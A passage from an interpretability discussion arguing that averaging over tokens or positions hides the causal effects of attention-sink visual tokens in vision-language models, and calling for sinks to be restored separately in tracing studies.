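Averages can hide the effects of sinks because sinks are so few. If ten of 576 visual tokens each had an indirect effect of 10 points and the others had none, the average over all visual tokens would be 0.17 points. Averaging each position over photographs can also hide these effects. A sink with an effect of 10 points that occupies a given position in 5% of photographs would add half a point to the average at that position.

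Averaging by position therefore favours tokens at positions that matter in every image. Basu and colleagues averaged the contribution of each visual token to the question and found the strongest contributions from tokens 540 to 576, about the last row and a half of the image. They suggest that these tokens summarise the image, but Neo and colleagues found no effect when they blocked attention from the last row to the other visual tokens. Sinks whose positions change with the background could contribute just as much in individual photographs without standing out in the average.

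Restoring all the visual tokens together avoids the small average but does not show which of them matter. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) replaced hidden states in nine models and split the effect by token type. Replacing those of text tokens changed at most 2% of answers, while image tokens accounted for nearly all of the effect. The image tokens included any visual sinks, so the result does not show whether the models used the object's patches or a summary stored in a sink.

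The effects of individual tokens may not add up to the effect of the group. For attention steps and MLPs, Liu, Zhong and colleagues found that restoring a whole pathway had, on average, only 32% of the combined size of its components' separate effects. If the effects of sinks overlap in the same way, each sink could have a large effect by itself even though one would be enough.

The researcher therefore has to restore the sinks separately from the other visual tokens, and restore an equal number of ordinary tokens for comparison. No tracing study of a vision-language decoder appears to have done this, so it is still unknown how much of the effect of restoring visual tokens comes from sinks.
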